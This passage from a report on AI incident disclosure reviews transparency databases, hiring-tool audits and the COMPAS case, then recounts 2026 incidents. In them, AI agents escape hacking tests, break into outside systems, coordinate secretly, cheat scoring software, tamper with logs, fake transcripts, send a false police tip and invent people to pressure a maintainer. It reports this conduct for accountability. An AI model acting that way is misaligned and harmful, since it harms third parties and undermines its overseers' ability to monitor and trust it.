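Neither result explains why companies stay silent. Drawing on experience with the database, McGregor suggests that companies need to catalogue accidents to improve their products, but that an injured customer could use the same catalogue to sue them. They find it easier to cooperate on security flaws, where they face a common enemy. This explanation fits the economic theory of secrecy, but it is one expert's judgement. A survey of developers would be a better test, but it would have to guarantee anonymity, because a company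 that explained why it had hidden an incident would be admitting that it had one.

### The missing total

The share of incidents that stay hidden is

*hidden share = 1 − (public incidents ÷ all incidents)*.

Roughly 1,600 AI incidents are public, based on the AI Incident Database. If there have been 2,000 incidents in total, 20 per cent are hidden, but if there have been 100,000, 98.4 per cent are. The IBM survey suggests that the total is far higher than 2,000, but it cannot establish the actual number.

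Estimating the total from the overlap between two lists, as with the bird strikes, works only if the lists are independent. The AI Incident Database and the OECD monitor are not independent, because both rely heavily on the news, so an incident that no journalist covered will usually be missing from both. A large overlap would therefore make the public record look more complete than it is.

Instead of waiting for staff to report mistakes, hospitals can have trained reviewers search a sample of patients' records for signs of harm. Chincholikar and Chawla cite a 2011 study that concluded harmful events in hospitals might be ten times as common as earlier measurements had suggested. To do the same for AI, inspectors would need to draw a random sample of companies' activity logs.

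## What is published about individual AI decisions

A random sample of records could also reveal harm that nobody had recognised as an incident. When an AI system wrongly rejects an application for a loan, benefit or job, the applicant will often blame bad luck or their own shortcomings. They see only one decision, so they cannot tell whether the system keeps making the same mistake with people like them.

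### What 10,000 records can reveal

Suppose a lender's system wrongly refuses 3 per cent of applicants from group A and 1 per cent from group B (all figures are invented). Among 10,000 applicants, half from each group, that makes 150 wrongful refusals in group A and 50 in group B. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. With only 100 applicants, the expected numbers are 1.5 and 0.5, which are too close to distinguish from chance.

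This comparison works only if the records show which refusals were wrong. Suppose the lender also correctly refuses 30 per cent of each group, and the records give only each applicant's group and result. An analyst would see 1,650 refusals in group A and 1,550 in group B. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 30, and the lender could reply that group A had slightly weaker finances. The analyst also needs each applicant's data to check who qualified and find the errors.

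A right to an explanation gives each person part of the record of their own case. *Record Sufficiency* (2026) quotes the EU's AI Act, which entitles people affected by certain high-risk systems to learn the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". An explanation may help one applicant appeal, as it helped the Austrian phone customer. But if 150 people each receive one, they will not see a pattern across their cases unless somebody collects and compares the explanations.

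### Billions of content-moderation decisions

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they remove or restrict a post, product listing or account. The statement covers what the platform restricted, the facts and the rule it relied on, whether it used automation, and how to appeal. Platforms also send a version without personal data to the European Commission's public *DSA Transparency Database*, which reports about 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms in the latest 180 days. Platforms fully automated 43 per cent of these decisions.

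Most of these entries have little to do with free speech. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, an independent recount, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total, with Google Shopping alone delisting hundreds of millions of products a month.

The entries are also unreliable. Large platforms must also publish periodic reports on their moderation. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under DSA bring enhanced clarity* explains that the Commission aligned the categories in these reports with those in the database so that outsiders could compare the two. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) makes that comparison for eight social media platforms in the second half of 2025. The table gives its counts of actions that five platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own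 rules, and the two columns should match.

| Platform | Actions in the database | Actions in the platform's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| Snapchat | 0.7 million | 19.8 million |
| YouTube (excluding advertisements) | 0.2 million | 30.0 million |
| X | none | 20.9 million |

Trujillo and colleagues suspect that different teams within each company prepare the two sets of figures and interpret the rules differently, so the gaps do not prove that anyone hid something. Some of the entries are hard to believe, though. X labelled almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as concerning synthetic media. It also reported that it made practically every decision without automation and on the same day the post appeared. Half of its statements reached the database more than 30 days after the decision, although the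 law requires platforms to send them without undue delay.

Platforms must also report how well their automated moderation works, but a single figure can mislead. YouTube reported 98.9 per cent accuracy for users' posts but a recall of 0.15 per cent. Recall is the share of rule-breaking posts that the system catches. If 100 of 10,000 posts break the rules, a system that flags nothing is still 99 per cent accurate, because it is right about the other 9,900. Most of YouTube's competitors reported recall above 85 per cent, so YouTube may have calculated its figure differently.

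Even accurate entries would not show whether a decision was right, because they leave out the post itself. They also cover only restrictions, so without the posts that a platform left up, nobody can calculate what share of posts it removed or whether it removed more from one group of users than from another. *Automated Transparency* (2024), an early study of the database, concluded that its structure gives platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclose.

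Appeals provide some evidence about errors. Independent dispute bodies reviewed more than 1,800 cases involving major platforms and overturned the platform's decision in 52 per cent of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this does not mean that platforms get half of their decisions wrong. One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, reported that in the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms were unable or unwilling to supply the content it needed for an independent review.

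### Registers of government algorithms

Some governments publish registers that describe their AI systems, but not records of individual decisions. A benefit claimant can learn from a register entry that an algorithm helps select claims for inspection, but usually not how often it selects the wrong ones.

In November 2021, Britain launched its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template and public repository for descriptions of the algorithmic tools that public bodies use. More than two years later, the repository held about six records. The government then made the standard compulsory for central departments, and the total reached 59 by May 2025, according to Data in government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Tesseract Academy's later *Algorithmic transparency corpus* contains 136 records from 73 public bodies.

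The British government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for every relevant tool that its departments had identified by March of that year. *Designing transparency for government AI* says the government kept this promise, which did not cover the many public bodies attached to departments. The government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* lets officials withhold details that could harm commercial interests or law enforcement, or help people game a system.

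The Dutch register is one of the few public lists of AI systems that someone has compared with a much fuller private one. For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Dutch national audit office, asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they used or had recently tried. All 70 replied, listing 433 systems, of which 22, or 5 per cent, were in the public register. Not every system had to be registered, and only 120 of the 433 were in active use. The auditors relied on what the organisations told them, so the true total may be higher.

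Dutch MPs repeatedly complained about slow registration, and ministries promised to register their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025. The Dutch government told parliament that the Algorithm Register held 675 descriptions in January 2025. By June 2026 it held 1,450. The register's *Dashboard* (2026) listed only 41 of these as high-risk AI, and dozens of municipalities had joined without publishing anything. The count of 41 is hard to interpret because organisations classify their own systems. The Algemene Rekenkamer warned that they have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label, which brings stricter legal requirements.

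### New York's compulsory audits

New York City requires something closer to the comparison between groups A and B. Since July 2023, under Local Law 144, employers that use certain automated tools to screen job applicants must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. The main figure is

*impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group*.

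If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, but the city does not require employers to meet that threshold.

Few employers have published audits or the notices that the law requires for applicants. Researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies. There was no central repository, and some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address.

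A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, because the employer may not use such a tool or may have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition. *Null Compliance* (2024) takes its title from this uncertainty. Job applicants therefore cannot treat an employer's silence as bad news, just as customers cannot treat an AI developer's silence as bad news when they do not know which developers have had incidents.

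The researchers described by Consumer Reports suspected that employers were posting favourable audits and withholding the rest. They suggested that a company's lawyers might consider breaking the disclosure law "less risky than providing evidence for" discrimination suits. If so, the published audits would be as unrepresentative as published arbitration awards can be. But Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits, so employers did publish some unfavourable results.

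The published audits reveal little about any particular employer. The law lets auditors pool data from several companies that use the same tool, and Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the company that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies appear to have published some of the same results. Auditors who lacked enough real data could use test data, and some audits used scores from a random number generator, which cannot show how a tool treats real applicants.

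Many applicants also did not state their race or sex. If, besides the 100 men and 100 women, another 50 women had applied without stating their sex, the women's true selection rate could be as low as 40 ÷ 150, or 27 per cent, or as high as 90 ÷ 150, or 60 per cent. Their impact ratio could then be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. When Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the real audits, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledged that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. The figure fell to 28 per cent if those applicants resembled the ones who stated their race and sex.

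The city has done little to enforce the law. New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called enforcement "ineffective" in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one apparent breach, while the comptroller's staff found 17 among the same companies, RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports. The law may still have changed some employers' behaviour. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) found that some had stopped using the tools. This could protect applicants from a biased system or expose them to biased human recruiters instead.

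### When the method is a trade secret

In the early 2010s, Houston's school district used software from the company SAS to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The software estimated how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results, but SAS kept its equations and source code secret. Teachers sued, arguing that they could not check the scores that threatened their jobs. The district replied that it had given them enough information and that the constitution did not entitle them to a company's trade secrets.

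In 2017 a federal judge ruled that the teachers' claim could go to trial. The district did not check the scores itself, and correcting one teacher's score could change those of all the others. The judge accepted that SAS could keep its secrets, but reasoned that a public employer might then have to stop using the scores for dismissals. He rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable for any reasonable employer to use. The district settled later that year and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify. The public did not learn how many scores had been wrong.

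Eric Loomis was less successful in Wisconsin, where a judge had sentenced him to six years in prison after seeing a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score's validity without knowing how the program weighed its factors, which its maker, Northpointe, treated as a trade secret. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the state's supreme court upheld the sentence because he could check the answers used to calculate his score and the judge had other reasons for the sentence. But the court required future reports containing COMPAS scores to warn judges about the program's secrecy and other limitations.

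By checking his answers, Loomis could learn that the program had his age wrong, but not that it gave age too much weight. Reading the code might not have settled that question either, because no one can tell from a formula alone how often its predictions come true. Journalists at ProPublica tested the program's predictions without the code. They used a public-records request to obtain COMPAS scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with new crimes over the next two years. Among those not charged, the program had rated about 45 per cent of Black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants as medium or high risk.

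Northpointe replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both findings can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups of 1,000 people, 60 per cent of those rated high-risk reoffend, as do 20 per cent of those rated low-risk. If the program rates 750 people in the first group as high-risk, 500 people in that group don't reoffend, and 300 of them were rated high-risk. If it rates 250 people in the second group as high-risk, 700 don't reoffend, and 100 of them were rated high-risk. Among people who don't reoffend, the share rated high-risk is therefore 60 per cent in the first group and 14 per cent in the second, although each rating means the same chance of reoffending in both. People still disagree about which measure of fairness matters more, but they could hardly have had this debate without the records.

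### What privacy costs, and what it protects

The file ProPublica released included defendants' names and dates of birth. Florida's criminal records are largely public, but a downloadable file makes it much easier to find someone's arrest years later. Publishing loan or benefit decisions in this form would be worse, because it would expose people's finances or health.

Removing names is often not enough to keep people anonymous. If only one 62-year-old from a small ethnic group applied for a loan in a particular town, a table by age, group and town would reveal the lender's decision to anyone who knew that person. Statisticians can reduce the risk by adding a random number to each count. If a lender changed the 150 and 50 wrongful refusals by up to 10 each, they would still be at least 80 apart. But in a town with three wrongful refusals in one group and one in the other, changes of that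 size would hide the difference.

Small minorities lose most from this kind of protection because their counts are the easiest to obscure. New York's law has a similar effect because it lets auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The audits often gave no ratio for Native Americans or Pacific Islanders. Audits are also less informative when applicants decline to state their race, though applicants may have good reason not to trust an employer with that information.

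Researchers could instead study full records in a secure facility and publish only the results. The DSA gives approved researchers a right to some platform data, but Trujillo and colleagues say they have met substantial obstacles in using it. A regulator could also do the analysis itself, but outsiders would then have to trust its work.

Such access would make a small set of records more useful than a much larger public one. ProPublica's file covered only about as many people as the DSA database receives entries in half a minute, but it allowed a test of COMPAS because it included people with both low and high scores and recorded their race and what happened next. Researchers could learn more about content moderation from a random sample of 10,000 of a platform's decisions, including decisions to leave posts up, if they could also see the posts. If they could agree on which decisions were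 wrong, they could estimate the platform's error rate to within about one percentage point, which is impossible with the 3.8 billion entries in the DSA database.

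## AI incidents of 2026, from the event to its disclosure

In the summer and autumn of 2026, it became public that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had got into other organisations' computer systems, mostly during tests. Several of the accounts give dates, so we can measure how long the company took to notice each incident and how long it then took to tell the public.

### How long each incident stayed secret

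The best-known incident took place in July. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. In June, OpenAI's models had also entered four Australian government websites without permission. *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the most serious case. OpenAI had asked a test model how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in Victoria. The model couldn't find the figure, so it broke into a statistics service for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took internal files and login details. OpenAI said its models took no records about individual patients.

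Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems in four incidents during hacking tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes two other episodes. In one, a Claude model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US visa form found the real form on a State Department website, and Anthropic's tests ended up filing 20 incomplete applications. In the other, a model sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide.

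The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, also had an incident. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise, in 10 of which agents took unauthorised action on the live internet. In the worst run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies while an outside lab was testing it.

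| Incident | Event | Developer or tester noticed | Affected party told | Government told | First public account | Event to first public account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July | 20 July | EU's AI Office | 16 July, Hugging Face | 5 days |
| OpenAI models on Australian government sites | June (Medicare: 18 June) | Mid-August | 10–24 September | The agencies themselves | By 23 September, Australia's prime minister | About 97 days |
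| Three Claude incidents in hacking tests | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July | – | 30 July, Anthropic | 91–120 days for the earliest |
| A fourth Claude incident | January | August | By 9 September | – | 9 September, Anthropic | 221–251 days |
| Claude's visa applications | May and August | – | By 9 October | State Department and White House, by 9 October | 9 October, Anthropic | 131–161 days for the earliest |
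| Claude's false tip to police | July | Late September | Early October | The police themselves | 9 October, Anthropic | 70–100 days |
| AISI's test | 25–28 July | 28 July | Before 4 August | AISI is part of the government | 4 August, AISI | 10 days |
| Gemini in an outside lab's test | – | – | – | – | Google, when the Wall Street Journal asked | Nearly two months |

Most of the dates come from the organisations' own statements. The AI Incident Database's *Services Australia* page gives the date of the Medicare intrusion. Where a developer gave only the month, the last column shows the shortest and longest possible delay.

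Each delay has two parts:

*time hidden = time to notice + time to publish*.

OpenAI took about 58 days to notice the Medicare intrusion, and the public heard about it roughly 39 days later. In the earliest of the three Claude incidents, Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to notice, then published within a week. The false tip to the police went unnoticed for about two months and became public within three weeks of its discovery. AISI, by contrast, noticed after three days and published seven days later. In most of these cases the longer delay came before discovery, so a disclosure deadline that starts at discovery would not shorten it.

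Hugging Face detected the intruders itself, but two of the organisations that Claude had broken into did not know about the break-ins until Anthropic contacted them. If Anthropic had said nothing, those incidents might never have become public.

Every OpenAI and Google incident in the table became public because a victim, a head of government or a newspaper disclosed it before the company did or forced its disclosure. Anthropic and AISI announced their own incidents, both after the Hugging Face break-in had made the subject front-page news.

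### The warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI published a short statement on 21 July and a full technical report on 26 August, in which it was unusually frank about what it had missed. According to OpenAI, the agents were meant to work separately, but in May some began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service. A few also reached the internet when they should not have been able to. An internal team saw signs of both around 26 May.

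On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that there was no need to stop it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with this decision. On 5 July, after the shared service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. The responders closed the gaps they knew about, and testing resumed on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet the next day and inside Hugging Face's systems by 11 July.

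OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know at the time that the agents had a message board or why it mattered. So the company had most of the information it needed, but it was spread across different people. NASA had a similar problem with the foam that fell off the shuttle Atlantis. Outsiders could not have helped OpenAI interpret the June alarm, because they did not know about it.

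According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, still unaware that its own agents were the attackers, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its agents' role because they had also been attacking its internal systems, which set off another alarm on 19 July. Investigators then found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files. When they called Hugging Face on 20 July, they learned that its staff had found an OpenAI address in their own records.

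Hugging Face would therefore probably have identified the source without OpenAI's help. It published a 23-page report in late July, about a month before OpenAI's, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's report. But a victim can mainly describe what happened on its own computers. Other developers would most want to know about the alarm of 27 June and the decision to let the test continue, which are in OpenAI's records. A company that reads OpenAI's report can check whether its own on-call staff have clear instructions to stop a test, and whether anyone would tell them that agents were communicating.

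### What METR's investigation added

A week after OpenAI's first statement, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called on developers to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the worst. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation of this incident. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific (2026), which reprinted the opening of their report. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that they did the work without payment.

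The investigators found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 took part in the attack. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarised the sequence in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. The agents found a way to cheat on every task in the test within four hours. They then spent days working together to get the scoring software to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs along the way.

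Early news reports on the attack, such as one in The Decoder, described the agents as breaking in to steal the test's answers, but the investigators concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked. An engineer who believed the early reports might secure only the answers, and agents looking for information about the scoring would still have a reason to break out.

The investigators also found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined were fakes. Ezell and colleagues put activity logs first among the records an investigator needs, but logs are much less useful if the agent under investigation can falsify them. A regulator that receives a company's logs would have to ask how the company protected them from its own models.

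The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, which Greenblatt describes as the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. That period excludes most of the missed warnings in May and June, as well as the agents' actions on 19 July inside OpenAI's own network. To read all 70,000 messages in six days, three people would each have had to read nearly 3,900 a day, so the investigators must have relied on samples or software. OpenAI could also redact the report. The investigators stated that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions.

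The investigators studied why the agents behaved as they did, while OpenAI investigated why its own staff had not stopped them. In aviation, the NTSB would examine both questions and decide for itself how far back to look.

OpenAI made some changes quickly. It blocked the hacking test on 20 July, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the experimental model that had done most of the damage. It also held back its largest planned training run, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. For the longer term, OpenAI promised tighter network controls, closer monitoring of agents' reasoning and a central process for responding to incidents. The central process addresses the failure in June most directly, but it is only a plan, so it is not yet clear that the next alarm will reach the right person.

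### Anthropic's search of its own logs

In July 2026 an AI developer openly learned from another's failure, a kind of learning that studies of airlines and railways could only infer from statistics. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) states that the company began searching its records for similar incidents in response to OpenAI's disclosure. The search started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's first statement.

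Anthropic examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Six of them led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, left the connection live. In the most serious case, Claude obtained login details and reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. In another, it published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers within about an hour.

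Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on the day it began the search. By 24 July it had identified three break-ins, which had gone unnoticed for up to four months. It contacted the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement. By then, two of the organisations had begun repairs.

OpenAI published its full technical report almost four weeks later, so Anthropic did not need it to act. Another developer needed only the news that agents could escape from a test to know what to look for. This weakens the security argument for silence, since a developer can publish such a warning without explaining how the attack worked. Developers may still learn other things from the full report, such as how to respond to an alarm.

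Anthropic's first search missed an incident, a break-in from January. Staff found it in August while preparing transcripts for an outside review by METR, which had not yet started. It was in a set of tests that also had internet access but had not been searched. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, from which software selected 9.2 million, or about 2 per cent, for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

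OpenAI also found the Australian intrusions by searching its old records. AISI said it was auditing its past tests after its own incident. In a statement quoted in Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*, Irregular claimed that the discoveries had pushed the whole industry to investigate more deeply. But Irregular built the tests in which Claude escaped, so it has an interest in presenting the problem as industry-wide. Anthropic is the only developer that has clearly attributed its search to a failure at another company.

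### Where the lesson did not reach

AISI's agents misbehaved between 25 and 28 July, several days after OpenAI's announcement. AISI, whose purpose is to find dangerous behaviour in AI models, knew about the announcement but still gave the agents open internet access, as it normally did. It later admitted that it had not reconsidered this practice quickly enough as models improved. It had no system for monitoring the test live, and its staff noticed the problem only because general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic.

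Anthropic also applied the lesson too narrowly at first. Nineteen of the 20 visa applications date from August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). By then Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests and published its account of the three break-ins. A company looking for break-ins could easily overlook the applications, because filling in a form is not hacking. Anthropic regards these incidents as much less severe than the break-ins, and the State Department processed none of the applications.

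Anthropic's understanding of its incidents also changed over time. On 30 July it described its three cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' behaviour. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discussed them together with AISI's incident and also identified two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model reasons its way to a convenient conclusion, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In October, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) studied the nine runs in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model had misbehaved in AISI's test. Anyone who read only the July announcement would have seen only the earlier, more flattering diagnosis.

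We cannot tell from this whether incidents became rarer. Anthropic's search was valuable because it uncovered old break-ins and led to repairs, but measuring prevention would require knowing how many tests each developer ran before and after July, and how many went wrong.

### Reasons for waiting

OpenAI handled the Australian case worst. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reports that the company found the intrusions in mid-August but did not tell the Medicare agency and Victoria's health department until 10 September, and then it used a general email address. It told a crime statistics bureau on 18 September. The last of the four agencies heard on 24 September, after the prime minister had revealed the Medicare intrusion at a press conference in New York.

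OpenAI had wanted to finish its internal investigation before sharing findings. It later conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings earlier, and it apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, repeated the admission to Australian lawmakers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). OpenAI has promised a taskforce of local experts, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of the year.

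It is reasonable to wait for the full facts before publishing a technical report, but not before warning the victim. The model had taken login details from the Medicare service, and the agency could not change passwords it did not know were compromised. Within four days of starting its search, Anthropic contacted the organisations Claude had broken into, and it was still investigating months later.

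*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), Anthropic's October report on the forms, does not name the organisations involved, because naming them might expose weaknesses in their systems and because they had asked not to be named. Anthropic had already notified each government agency and briefed the White House. These are good reasons to withhold a name, but news reports soon identified the State Department and the Philadelphia police.

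The police complained that Anthropic had taken about two months to detect and report the false tip. The White House responded to the October report by telling developers to disclose incidents immediately (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The law had probably not required Anthropic to publish any of it.

When reporting is voluntary, the company can also choose which questions to answer. In August, Casar's office asked Anthropic whether anyone there or at Irregular had noticed suspicious activity before 23 July, and whether anybody was responsible for checking the network logs. Anthropic did not address this in its reply, so the office asked again. OpenAI had answered much the same question about itself in its technical report, although doing so did some harm to its reputation.

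### Legal risk and the dismissed researchers

Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would value a candid report as much as another developer would. OpenAI's report, for example, acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026) that the state considers the Hugging Face attack a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. The alarms of 27 June and 5 July are directly relevant to whether OpenAI could have foreseen it. Lawyers at other companies may conclude that OpenAI should have published less.

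They would be drawing the wrong lesson if the state could have obtained the same records through discovery. But a company can make discovery harder by having experts work for its lawyers, which can let it withhold their work from its opponents in an American court. OpenAI says some of its outside experts were hired to help its lawyers. If fear of lawsuits leads developers to investigate only through their lawyers, other engineers may never see the findings.

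Employees can also disclose information, but OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers has raised doubts about how freely they can talk. On 9 October the company announced that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

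The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders cannot tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and which rules covered it. OpenAI could have had a legitimate complaint, because an outside evaluator's access does not entitle every employee to send it anything they choose. But even a justified dismissal can make colleagues more cautious if they do not know what was forbidden. An investigation like METR's depends on staff to explain the logs and mention records the investigators have not thought to request. Staff who fear losing their jobs will probably answer only the questions they are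 asked.

### The incidents nobody has reported

The table contains only incidents that became public, and they are unlikely to be typical. According to The Decoder, METR had already documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. Anthropic accounts for half the rows partly because it looked for incidents, and a developer that never searched its logs would not appear in the table.

Almost all of these incidents also happened during tests or training, where developers keep transcripts and can search them months later. When an agent exceeds its instructions while working for a customer, the developer may delete the record after 30 days or never store it. With 30-day deletion, a search like Anthropic's in July would have found nothing from April.

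## Disclosure rules for AI incidents, judged by the evidence

California and the European Union already had laws on reporting AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The public did not learn of that break-in, or any of the year's other incidents, through either law. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, points out that the public heard instead from AI companies, their victims, independent researchers and government testers.

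Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven) had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### The rules compared

Three American states have similar laws for "frontier developers", companies that train general-purpose models using more than 10^26 computing operations. California's law is Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Its reporting rules are in New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026). Illinois followed in July with SB 315, now Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*. The New York and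 Illinois laws take effect in January 2027.

The EU's AI Act has two separate rules for reporting serious incidents. Article 55 requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report to national authorities. The EU has postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027, so Article 73 will have little effect before then.

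Fischer and Presta note that no US federal law clearly requires developers to report escapes by their agents. In October 2026 the federal standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which lists ten practices for handling incidents during training and testing. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for advanced AI. The practices are voluntary, as is the guidance on securing tests that Johnson described in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026).

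The last scheme in the table, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), is only a proposal. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has published a plan for participating organisations to tell one another about failures. *Safe for Whom*, a CircleID article by the pilot and former UN official Gabriel Accascina, describes and criticises the plan.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU AI Act | US federal practices | SAFE |
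|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death, injury or catastrophe; some deception by a model | Same | Same | Death, serious harm, major disruption of infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights | An agent's significant uninstructed action against its operator's controls | Members' findings, mainly on security |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in danger | Same as New York | "Without undue delay" (Art. 55); 2, 10 or 15 days (Art. 73) | Voluntary | Voluntary |
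| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency agency and attorney general | AI Office (Art. 55); national authorities (Art. 73) | NIST, NSA and CISA | Participating organisations |
| Near misses | Only some deception | Same | Same | No | Yes | No duty |
| Published | Anonymous yearly summary from January 2027 | The same from January 2028 | The same by January 2029 | No duty to publish reports | Developers decide | Perhaps some findings |
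| Protection for the reporter | Safety staff who tell officials or managers | None in the reporting section | As in California | EU whistleblower law | None | Reports stay among members |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Art. 55) | None | None |

The American states set a very high threshold. California defines a "catastrophic risk" as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of destroying more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident, and Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026) uses the same definition. According to a California Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 limited some categories of incident to those that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

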